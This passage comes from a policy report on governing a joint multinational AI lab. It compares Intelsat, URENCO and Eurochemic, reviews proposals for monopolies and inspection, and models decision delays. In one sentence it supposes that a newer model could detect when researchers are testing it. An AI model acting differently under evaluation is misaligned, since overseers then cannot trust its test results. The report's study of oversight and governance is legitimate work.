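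The members could also raise more money without making everyone pay, since no member had to contribute more than its share of the original 200 million dollars. If the committee wanted more, willing members could cover the part that others declined and receive larger shares, and therefore more votes. This would suit a frontier lab, whose costs keep rising, better than CERN's fixed scale. But the members had to hold a special conference before total contributions could exceed 300 million. If an AI project's costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, they would pass a limit set 50 per cent above the original budget in less than six months.

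Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965. Comsat had ordered it before the agreements existed, and new members had four weeks to pay their share of what Comsat had already spent. Early Bird is therefore weak evidence of how fast a new multinational venture can build something, but it does show that a treaty need not interrupt work a capable company has already begun. The next stage was slower. The members had hoped for basic global coverage in late 1967 and achieved it in 1969.

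### Intelsat as a model for AI

Hadshar argues that Intelsat shows governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. The United States could have built the system alone, but partners made it more acceptable abroad. The partners got access to the technology and some say over its use. The talks were quick because only a few allies took part, the Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and everyone postponed the hardest questions. Hadshar considers Intelsat a promising model if governments want a joint AI project, but doesn't claim that such a project is desirable.

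The main limit of the comparison with Intelsat is that the United States dominated satellite technology. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and settled for the best terms they could get. The United States leads in AI too, but it depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips, and partners with that much leverage may hold out for longer. Frontier AI also has more military uses than communications satellites had, and private companies own it, whereas the American government controlled the rockets that Comsat needed.

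Intelsat also faced little competition, which matters more for the question of pace. The telephone company AT&T had planned its own satellite network, and Hadshar thinks this would probably have been the fastest route to an international system, though not a global one. The American government did not want an AT&T monopoly that served only rich countries, so it gave the job to Comsat and pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to new undersea cables. The interim agreements then committed the members to a single global system. Intelsat is poor evidence that a joint project can move faster than private rivals, because the government had held back the strongest one.

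### The permanent terms

In return for a quick and favourable deal, the United States promised to renegotiate it. The members aimed to have permanent terms in force by January 1970, but their first conference met only in February 1969, and they did not agree on a text until May 1971. The agreement entered into force on 12 February 1973, after two-thirds of the member states, holding two-thirds of the shares, had accepted it, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

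Intelsat's new agreements took four years to go from the first conference to entry into force, and a leading AI developer would release about 16 models in that time. The delay did little harm to Intelsat because the interim agreements stayed in force and Comsat kept working. The new agreements limited the American vote to 40 per cent and ended Comsat's management after a transition that lasted until 1979. They also made it easier for members to set up regional satellite systems.

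Competition grew from then on, first from national and regional satellites and then from fibre-optic cables. Intelsat had to cut its prices in rich countries, and it had to cut them in poor countries too because its rules forbade charging different customers different prices. With the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to subsidise influence abroad. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, and SES, a satellite company in Luxembourg, bought it in 2025.

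### URENCO and the Treaty of Almelo

URENCO's founders were more equal. By the late 1960s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each developed gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium atoms used in reactor fuel from heavier ones. In December 1969 a British minister announced a joint venture with plants at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands, according to Hansard (1969). Centrifuges can also make material for nuclear weapons, so the governments wanted to control closely who got the technology.

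Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. All three had to ratify it, and West Germany did so last, in July 1971 (Dutch Treaty Database, *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*, 1970). A separate secrecy agreement took effect on the day of signature (Dutch Treaty Database, *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification*, 1970), so the partners had common rules for protecting secrets while they waited for ratification. A joint AI project could also adopt secrecy rules at signature, since its researchers would need to discuss training methods well before the last parliament voted.

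The treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), puts one representative of each government on a Joint Committee, which decides everything unanimously. The committee controls secrecy, exports of equipment and knowledge, the ownership of the companies, the sites of major plants, and safeguards against weapons use, and can give the companies binding orders on these subjects. The companies run the plants and find the customers. During construction of the first plants, the committee also had to approve contract clauses with major financial consequences.

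The governments promised not to compete with their own venture. A government that wanted to start new commercial research on centrifuges had to offer it to the joint companies first, and could proceed alone only if they did not accept within four months. It then had to offer them the results on the same terms. No government could give notice to leave during the first ten years. But a government that wanted more enrichment capacity for its own customers could insist on it by supplying whatever money the others would not.

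### Three rival centrifuges

Despite these promises, the partners did not settle on a common centrifuge. They had meant to choose one design and build it everywhere, but each had already spent heavily on its own. In 1974 they agreed to continue all three national designs and see which worked best, according to a 2005 expert report for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first commercial-scale plants started in about 1977.

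Ownership split along national lines as well. At first each partner was to own a third of every plant. But the partners disagreed about when to build and how to sell, so by the mid-1970s the host country paid two-thirds and the other two shared the rest. The host's share later rose to 90 per cent. By then URENCO was three national companies working in partnership, and it became a single international business only in 1993. It put plant design in Britain, manufacturing in the Netherlands and research in Germany.

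The IAEA report calls URENCO a good model and says that its separation of political from business decisions never disrupted operations. This is fair to the Joint Committee but makes the history sound smoother than it was. The companies took more than twenty years to combine their research properly, even with only three members and a treaty requiring it. Centrifuge makers could tolerate the delay because their machines run for decades. Three national laboratories in a joint AI project might be as reluctant as the URENCO companies were to abandon past work, and if they kept three competing training programmes, each would get only a third of the chips.

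### Stolen designs and sealed machines

The worst failure of control came from outside the committee and the companies. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor to URENCO's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

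The treaty let any one of the three governments veto an export, but the veto could not stop exports that nobody sought permission for. The members of a joint AI project would therefore need common checks on contractors' staff as well as a vote on who may receive the model weights.

URENCO has since shared its machines without sharing the designs. In 2005 the three governments concluded an agreement with France, published by the UK government, that covered a joint venture in centrifuge technology with the French company Areva. Areva receives finished centrifuges as "black boxes", which it can run but may not open. According to the IAEA report, the European Commission insisted that Areva and URENCO keep competing to sell enriched uranium.

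A joint AI project could similarly let a member run a finished model on locked computers, but it would need better locks. Someone who opens a centrifuge learns how to build one but still has to make thousands, whereas one stolen copy of the weights is enough to run the model.

### Eurochemic

Twelve European governments signed the convention founding Eurochemic in December 1957, and Spain joined in 1959. They wanted to reprocess used nuclear fuel, which means dissolving it and separating out the uranium and plutonium for reuse. They also wanted to train specialists, since few people in Europe knew how to reprocess fuel.

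No country dominated Eurochemic. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention* (1958), Belgium's bill approving the convention, lists the company's 400 shares. France and West Germany each had 68, or 17 per cent, Belgium and Italy had 44 each, and Portugal had six. A board of directors ran the company under Belgian law, and a "Special Group" of government delegates oversaw it. The company's main tax privileges lasted five years, and extending them required every government's consent.

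The convention entered into force in July 1959. The bill had promised a plant before 1961, but Prince Albert of Belgium laid its first stone only in July 1960, and King Baudouin opened it exactly six years later. The budget rose from 21.4 to 35.75 million dollars, according to Belgoprocess' *Eurochemic*, a brochure from the company that took over the site. Contractors from the member countries built different parts of the plant so that each country could learn, much as ITER's members later divided the work of building their reactor.

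By the time Eurochemic's plant opened, France and West Germany were pursuing reprocessing on an industrial scale at home, while the plant could handle at most 60 tonnes a year. In 1971 French, German and British firms formed a cartel, UNIREP, to divide the European market among their own plants. Eurochemic's two largest shareholders therefore had national industries competing with it. Eurochemic processed about 212 tonnes in all and stopped in 1974.

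France and Germany were still shareholders at the end of 1981, according to a company report in the archive of the Laka Foundation, although Belgoprocess writes that they "quit the partnership". Only the Dutch and Turkish governments had formally left by then. France and Germany had given up their industrial ambitions but kept their shares, and nothing in the convention prevented this. The remaining members went on paying to manage the radioactive waste.

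Slow government decisions were only part of Eurochemic's trouble. The IAEA report attributes the trouble to the company's dependence on many governments for money and approval, but also to slower growth in nuclear power and too many reprocessing plants. Even with faster decisions, Eurochemic would still have had too small a plant in a crowded market. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996) gives the plant's size and national competition as the reasons Eurochemic never became the core of a European industry.

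Eurochemic did much better at training people. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90* (2019) praises its training of specialists, many of whom went on to senior jobs elsewhere. A joint AI research lab could count the same result as a success, but a joint frontier lab could not, because it would be training staff for its competitors.

### Comparing the three

| | Intelsat | URENCO | Eurochemic |
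|---|---|---|---|
| Founding countries | 11 | 3 | 12 |
| Signature to entry into force | Same day | 16 months | 19 months |
| Signature to first product | 7½ months (satellite already on order) | About 7 years (commercial plants) | 8½ years (plant opens) |
| AI models from one developer in that time | 3 | 28 | 35 |
| Largest owner | United States, 61% | None, equal thirds | France and West Germany, 17% each |
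| Who could block decisions | The United States, or a united Europe (on some matters for only 60 days) | Any of the three governments, on matters listed in the treaty | Any government, on extending tax privileges |
| What happened | Members privatised it in 2001 | Still operating | Stopped reprocessing in 1974 |

All three ventures were companies, so the company form does not explain these differences. Intelsat started fast because one member already had the technology and a manager at work. URENCO has lasted partly because its members promised not to compete with it, and partly because each government had a plant or a large share of the work at home. Since 1993, a country that left would also have had to rebuild the parts of the business located in the other two. Eurochemic had no leader, and its members had not promised not to compete with it.

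### What governments gain and give up

Separating oversight from management reduces the number of decisions that wait for governments. URENCO's managers don't need a vote to sign up a domestic customer or replace a pump. Matters that do go to the Joint Committee need answers from only three governments. In the earlier model, where replies take three weeks on average, all three would arrive after about five and a half weeks. If each government has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all three accept 86 per cent of the time. An AI project could tolerate that chance of rejection for one or two decisions per model cycle.

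The drawback is that governments have little say over anything they did not list. URENCO's founders knew in 1970 which dangers they feared, and inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. The dangers of AI are harder to list in advance. A treaty drafted in 2024 might have required governments' consent for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below that threshold. The Treaty of Almelo lets its committee respond to new technical developments, but only those that affect the business. An AI treaty would need a similar clause for safety, ideally one that let a single government pause a release for a fixed period, as Europe could pause an Intelsat contract for 60 days.

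Governments may also lose the knowledge they need to supervise the company. EURODIF, a French-led enrichment company founded in the 1970s, kept its technology exclusively French, while Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran bought shares in its output. This protected the secrets better than URENCO did. But the IAEA report points out that when EURODIF had to replace its ageing process with centrifuges, the other shareholders had no access to a detailed assessment of the risks and had to rely on France's judgment. Members of a frontier lab would have to trust a new technical plan several times a year.

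Intelsat's members had a similar problem with Comsat, which recommended satellite designs and compared bids and was also the largest owner. Their agreement allowed the committee to pick technicians from the member countries to help assess the designs, though Comsat had to approve each one. Members of a joint AI project could place researchers inside the company in the same way, if its security rules allowed them to see the work they were assessing.

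## Whether a joint AI project has to match private developers

Even if its managers had as much freedom as Intelsat's or URENCO's, a joint AI project would probably be slower than OpenAI or Anthropic, because governments would still have to set it up, fund it and approve some of its decisions. How much this matters depends on what the members want from the project. Speed would probably matter more to a government that fears a rival's military AI than to one that wants a dependable model for its tax office.

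### The case for matching the frontier

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Of all the proposals, this one requires the fastest project. A finished model costs almost nothing to copy, so either country could in principle end the race by giving the other its latest one, but neither could be sure it was getting the other's best. A joint lab would solve this problem only while it remained the best in the world, because each country would then know that the other had nothing better. The two countries would also need roughly equal shares of the chips that run the models.

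By this argument, even a short lag would give both countries a reason to restart their own programmes. But a lab can lead every public ranking while a secret project is ahead of it, so the two governments would need inspections as well as a good lab.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized countries face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they avoid those models, their economies and armed forces fall behind. The *Blueprint* argues that staying somewhat behind the leading developers would not help for long. Governments may stop companies from publishing powerful models, and the leaders can fund further development with revenue that followers lack. Using older models also makes the follower's whole economy less efficient. Researchers want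 to do leading work in strong teams, and the *Blueprint* partly blames a shortage of top researchers for Meta's struggle to reach the frontier despite its plentiful chips and data.

The argument about weakness is stronger than the one about dependency. Members with a model six months behind might lose a cyberwar, but they could still use it if a foreign supplier cut off access. They would lose six months of progress instead of all their AI services, and the supplier would gain less by threatening them. The *Blueprint* says a partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to have influence, and that one that fell short would still produce skilled staff, datasets and infrastructure. But it maintains that only competitive models would reduce both risks.

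Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets a lower goal. It argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". This goal seems more realistic, since the other G7 countries together had only about 7 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in October 2025, according to the *Blueprint*.

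### A monopoly

A joint project could move more slowly if it had no rivals. In Forethought's proposal for an AI version of Intelsat, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that members ban frontier training outside the project. He expects that once AI can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, far more capable systems could soon follow. Being able to pause for even a few months at that point could be hugely valuable, because researchers could study one model properly before training the next. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil made a related proposal in 2023 that combined an international consortium with a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train a model.

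However, MacAskill's project would have to be fast before it could be slow. He wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it is decisively ahead of everyone outside. Suppose that it then paused, and that an outsider had 1/*r* of its computing power but equally good methods. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, the outsider would catch up after

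12 × log *r* / log 6 months

This lead is about seven months if *r* is 3 and 15 months if *r* is 10. A council that met twice a year could lose the seven-month lead by postponing a decision twice.

The ban would also have to cover the countries that have much of the world's AI computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The United States and its allies could therefore restrict most of the world's chips, but they would need China's agreement for a real monopoly. MacAskill would offer countries that stopped frontier training cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a financial stake and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. These terms might persuade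 a small country, but China could reasonably doubt that a project run by its rivals would keep the promise.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare such monopolies to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. They expect some of the same obstacles. They also think better algorithms will probably let people build extremely capable AI on widely available hardware in the long run. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a training cap that started at 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ within two years to block the same capability, and inspectors would have far more computing centres to watch.

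MacAskill has since proposed a narrower monopoly in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. It would cover only large training runs meant to produce AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or help to create catastrophic technologies such as engineered diseases. Companies could still build and sell other advanced models. Only a handful of companies could afford runs this large, so the project could audit those companies during training or place supervisors inside them. MacAskill thinks the ban could work without a precise list of forbidden abilities, just as fraud is illegal even though no law can describe every form of it.

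This would be easier for companies to accept, but it is difficult to separate permitted models from forbidden ones. A good general programming model also helps with AI research, and programming models are among the companies' main products. MacAskill acknowledges that someone might also retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work. The size threshold could also miss important models. By Kaplan's account, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

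A successful monopoly would also be dangerous. Forethought warns that the first project to build such AI could become a de facto world government, so it prefers a coalition of democracies, working under temporary rules, to a single country. MacAskill also suggests giving the leaders of each founding country a way to shut down the data centres. This would help protect against one member seizing control, but less against founders acting together. He only tentatively supports an international project, partly because bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions. Slower decisions aren't necessarily safer, since researchers gain nothing from waiting three months for a council to approve a safety experiment.

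Governments could also slow private developers without creating a monopoly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three American proposals, none of them yet law, that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of that act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and a leading developer could release about six models in that time. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Such a rule would make it easier for a joint project to match released models, but companies might still build better ones for their own use.

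### How far behind followers are

The best available evidence on how closely a project could follow leading developers comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days after proprietary models they reached the same scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Other measurements of the lag vary with the test used.

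| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Time to reach earlier frontier scores | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined capability index | 4 months on average since January |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
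| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the British institute's figures, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the furniture test. The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests, and its results suggest that the shorter lags make open models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can prepare for a public test, or train on its questions by accident, but can't easily do either with a private one.

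A lag in time is also an imprecise measure of a difference in ability. Epoch AI estimates the lag at four months and the average gap in 2026 at eight points on its index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Still, these figures are evidence against the idea that a follower can't keep good staff. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, has stayed within months of the frontier, and it must have capable researchers to do so. The figures also weaken the *Blueprint*'s claim that leaders will steadily widen their lead for economic reasons. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap widened only slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, and Semafor reported in August that open-weight models were catching up in hacking.

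A follower needs less computing than the leader to reach the same result. If the computing required falls sixfold a year, a follower four months behind needs about 55 per cent of what the leader used, and one six months behind needs about 41 per cent. The follower also has to learn how the leader did it, from publications, hired staff or its own experiments.

Open-weight models also compete with a joint project. A government can already download one for free, and no supplier can take away its copy, although the licence may restrict its use. A joint lab six months behind the frontier would therefore offer members little that they could not get from Kimi, unless they distrusted Chinese models or expected the releases to stop. The *Blueprint* says the releases are likely to stop once models become dangerous enough. A lab founded only then would start years late, so members might reasonably fund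 one beforehand as insurance.

### Unreleased models and faster AI research

According to the technology website Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch AI infers that the measured lags understate how far followers are behind the companies themselves, because companies have models they haven't released. Anthropic's unreleased November model is one example. If a company used such a model internally for three months before releasing it, Kimi's lag of 93 days would become about six months. A joint lab could therefore match every model on the market and still have weaker tools than its rivals' researchers.

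This would matter more as AI did more of the research. Suppose that a follower is four months behind, and that the leader's progress then doubles in speed, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, while the follower's does not. After *t* months, with *t* at least 4, the follower's lag in time is

*t* − (*t* − 4)/2 months

| Time since the leader sped up | Lag in time | Gap in ability, in months of progress at the old speed |
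|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 |
| 1 year | 8 months | 16 |
| 2 years | 14 months | 28 |

The gap in ability grows much faster than the lag in time because the leader makes twice as much progress each month. Even if a follower copied quickly enough to stay four months behind, the gap in ability would double.

This is probably too pessimistic while companies sell their best models, because followers can use them for their own research. It becomes more realistic if companies keep those models to themselves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A follower might not quickly notice that it was falling further behind.

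### Work that does not require a leading model

A joint lab could study safety without training frontier models. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A method for making AI safer could likewise be useful to every developer, even if it came from a lab without a leading model.

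Such a lab would still need companies' newest models, preferably before release, because a technique that worked on last year's model might fail on a newer one that can detect when researchers are testing it. It would have to agree on access with the companies in advance instead of negotiating it each time.

Evaluation needs less money than training but has tighter deadlines. At the current rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together release a leading model about every six weeks. An evaluator that took three months to evaluate each model would always have two or more waiting, unless it had several teams. It would also miss the period before release, when its results could still change the developer's plans.

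Forethought suggests building AI that helps people manage rapid change, for example by forecasting, analysing policies or finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could fund such tools through grants and prizes, promise in advance to buy them, or have a joint project build them. Some of these tools might work well on older models. But a tool for forecasting the effects of new AI would be of little use if it was ready only after they had occurred.

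Reliable models for public services could be older still. A court or tax office may prefer a well-tested model that behaves the same way for two years to a more capable one that changes every three months. The *Blueprint* describes this as an unmet demand that mid-sized countries are well placed to meet because of their data protection and stable legal systems.

Security is the exception, because a public service could keep an old model for reading tax forms but would need current tools and fast updates to protect its computers. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using attacks it worked out from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

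### Inspection instead of a joint lab

Some critics argue that without a pause in private development, a joint lab would trail by two or three model generations. They think governments should instead agree on limits and create inspectors to enforce them. If a generation means one leading release, the lab would be six to nine months behind, which is close to the larger lags in the table. If it means a step like the one from GPT-5 to GPT-6, which took OpenAI 13 months, the lab would be two or three years behind. The open-weight developers have lagged by less than that, but they did not first have to assemble a new organisation from several governments.

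Inspection has considerable political support. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts. They also suggested a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI passed agreed thresholds. Canada, Germany and Australia were among the signatories, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not. Without the United States and China, inspectors would have no guaranteed access to most of the leading developers.

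An inspectorate could begin with a small staff and no large data centre, so it should cost much less than a frontier lab. It would still have to meet an evaluator's deadlines and employ people who understand the newest models. A joint research lab could train those people. The inspectorate and the joint lab compete for governments' attention more than they conflict, and a monopoly would need inspectors anyway.

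### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving frontier development to private companies but opening their ownership to the world. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments could buy shares. The host government, probably the American one, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Foreign shareholders would receive profits and some votes. He hopes this would make rival countries a little less eager to race, because they would gain from the leader's success.

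The plan could start at once, because the companies and the laws protecting their shareholders already exist. A "CERN for AGI" would need huge public funding and take time to set up, and Bostrom doubts that it could match the "breakneck development speed" of a company. He also thinks it would struggle to protect its secrets with staff from all over the world. It could achieve a monopoly only through a binding agreement among all capable countries, and countries willing to make one might accept a single jointly owned company instead. Bostrom concedes that some might defer more readily to an international lab than to an American company.

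Shares would do less for a country that worries about access to advanced AI. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict sales of it abroad for security reasons. A foreign government could then earn large dividends from a model that its own hospitals were not allowed to use. Its shareholder votes might not help much either, since Bostrom would allow special shares that give founders or selected countries more control.

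The plan also leaves the problem of slow government unsolved. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind if AI progress becomes very fast. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which commanders can't run by issuing regulations. Officials might have to meet the company regularly or work inside it. The host government would then need people with the authority to decide within days, much as a joint project would, and other governments would have to rely on the host's judgment.

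### The pace each purpose requires

The figures below are rough judgments based on current release rates and measured lags. They would become stricter if AI research sped up further.

| Purpose | Acceptable lag behind the best models | Time available for urgent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Assuring the United States and China that neither is ahead | None, including unreleased models | Days |
| Military or economic parity for other members | Up to about 3 months | Days to weeks |
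| Monopoly, before the ban takes effect | None | Days to weeks |
| Monopoly, once the ban works | None behind outsiders | Months, but less than the project's lead |
| Insurance against losing foreign models | About 6 months, or longer if open-weight releases stop | Weeks |
| Safety research | No leading model of its own, but access to others' within about 3 months | Weeks |
| Evaluation or inspection | No model of its own, but access before release | Days to a few weeks |
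| Reliable models for public services | A year or more | Months, but days for security fixes |
| Open global investment | No joint model | Days for the host's regulators |

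## How proposed AI projects would decide over one model year

A joint AI project seeking military or economic parity would have days or weeks to make an urgent decision, while one building models for tax offices could often take months. Current proposals differ in how precisely they specify who would make such decisions. One sets out vote shares and thresholds, while others mostly describe the kind of management the project should have.

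### Decision rules in the main proposals

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" has the most specific rules. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, while major ones would need two-thirds of all votes and the support of two-thirds of the founding countries. Companies would develop the models under contract.

With 52 per cent of the vote, the United States could block any proposal and pass any ordinary one alone. A major proposal would need almost 15 more percentage points and, with nine founders, the support of five of the other eight. The original Intelsat required the United States to win other members' support for large contracts. MacAskill's version would therefore buy chips faster if such purchases counted as ordinary business, but it would give the partners less influence.

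The Centre for Future Generations wants strong leadership for its proposed European laboratory, which would spend up to 35 billion euros in three years. The legal form it recommends, the EU joint undertaking, doesn't guarantee this. EuroHPC has the same form, and its director needs the board's approval twice to buy a supercomputer. The laboratory's founding regulation would have to let its director buy chips up to a stated limit without the board's approval.

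The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary on a planned Franco-German lab, recommends "agile governance" and leaders who understand both technology and politics. But such leaders might still need a vote to double a chip order. To make governance agile, the founders would need a rule such as a limit below which leaders can spend without a vote, or a deadline after which silence counts as consent.

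*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* calls for operational autonomy, which would presumably let managers restart a failed training run without asking anyone. It is less clear whether they could also adopt a new research plan that moved half of the year's computing time away from one member's favourite project. *Airbus for AI* would put the work in a company, but the company's managers would have only as much freedom as the founding agreement gave them. The A300's managers could choose suppliers because their governments had kept only a few decisions for themselves.

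The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has proposed a joint lab as part of a framework convention on AI. A framework convention states broad aims and leaves the details to later protocols, so governments would probably still have to negotiate how the lab would make decisions.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The founders of the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) have chosen to form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which needs a Commission decision but no treaty. The consortium did not yet exist when they launched the project on 2 December 2026. The Élysée says the Commission promised to speed up approval of the consortium. Paperjam's *IA* reports that the states still have to settle what each will contribute.

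EFAI is probably the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. In January 2026 the Initiative had the support of 30 leading researchers and was due to launch in late March, according to *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026). If they are the same project, it launched eight months late, and OpenAI released four leading models in the meantime. If the lab also meets its current target of the second quarter of 2027, it would begin operating 17 to 19 months after it was announced.

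The founders do not seem to have published voting rules. They have set up an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). But advisers don't normally approve budgets or sign contracts.

EU law partly determines how an EDIC makes decisions. An EDIC has an assembly of members, which appoints a director, and member states together must hold most of the assembly's votes, however much private members pay. Private partners have promised most of EFAI's first billion euros, so the largest funders could hold a minority of the votes, or none if they stay outside the consortium.

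The Digital Commons EDIC, an existing consortium that builds shared public software, gives an idea of how long EFAI might take to install a director. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, which also back EFAI, helped to found it. The Commission established it on 29 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission to launch Digital Commons EDIC* (2025). NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026) reports that the consortium's director started on 1 April 2026, after the founding states unanimously approved the appointment. If EFAI took as long, the Commission would have to approve it by late January 2027 for its director to start by the end of June. An interim director could start sooner.

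The statutes of the Digital Commons EDIC let its assembly decide when to close the EDIC down (European Commission, 2025). EFAI's statutes will need rules for much more urgent matters.

### EFAI's computing power

According to the Élysée, the states are only "planning" to provide the 100 million GPU-hours a year, for five years. That annual amount equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. xAI's Memphis site had about 200,000 GPUs after its first expansion, more than 17 times as many, and the largest private sites have grown since. Even the smallest of the EU's planned gigafactories would have nearly nine times as many GPUs as EFAI.

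At two dollars per GPU-hour, the promised computing time would be worth about a billion dollars over five years, roughly as much as the private partners' 800 million euros. But its value depends on which chips the states provide. LUMI-AI, a supercomputer planned for Kajaani in Finland, will have ten times the AI computing capacity of the existing LUMI, according to *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal* (Hart, 2026). An hour on one of its GPUs should be worth much more than an hour on one of LUMI's chips from 2021. By providing older chips, the states could deliver all the promised hours and still leave the researchers short of computing power.

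### Five decisions under three designs

Suppose a joint frontier lab faces five events in one year. Its engineers want to double their chip order, and its researchers want to switch to a better training method. Then a training run fails, an intruder gets into the network, and finally a model is ready for release.

Three versions of the lab face the same year:

- The **consensus lab** has seven members that contribute in kind and must all agree. Its council meets twice a year, like ITER's.
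- The **director's lab** has a common cash budget and a strong director. Its council meets four times a year, like CERN's.
- The **contractor's lab** uses MacAskill's voting rules with nine founders, and has already hired a company to develop its models.

The table shows how many weeks pass between a request and permission to act. It leaves out the time needed to deliver chips, repair software and test the model, which would add to the total under any design.

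| Event | Consensus lab | Director's lab | Contractor's lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling the chip order | 73 | 51 | 3 |
| Changing the research plan | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Restarting a failed training run | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Resuming work after a security incident | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Releasing the model | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 9 |

To order the chips, the consensus lab needs eight weeks for seven governments to agree and 65 weeks for one of them to run a tender. The 65 weeks come from LUMI-AI, whose tender Hart dates to May 2025 and whose contract Hart dates to 31 August 2026, at least 15 months later. The director's lab needs 39 weeks for a tender, which is CERN's average, and 12 weeks for its finance committee, the longest that step should take. The contractor doesn't have to run a public tender, but the order exceeds its spending limit, so it waits three weeks for the American government's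 reply.

In the consensus lab, a new research plan would change the division of work, so it has to go to the council. The council meets twice a year, so the average wait is three months. In the other two labs, the director or the company decides within a week.

After the failed run, the consensus lab waits three weeks for the government that owns the computing centre to let engineers change the equipment there. The director and the contractor can each order a restart the same day.

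Staff in all three labs disconnect the affected machines as soon as they discover the intruder, but they need approval to reconnect them. In the consensus lab, all seven governments must be satisfied that the network is safe. If each replies in one week on average instead of the usual three, getting all seven replies takes 2.6 weeks. In the other two labs, the director or the contractor's government supervisors decide in one week.

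Seven governments take almost eight weeks to approve a release unanimously. The director's lab waits an average of six and a half weeks for its next council meeting. In the contractor's lab, a release counts as a major decision and needs approval from the United States and five other founders. If replies take three weeks on average, the expected wait is about four weeks, provided those five founders together hold enough votes.

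### Chip orders and the other delays

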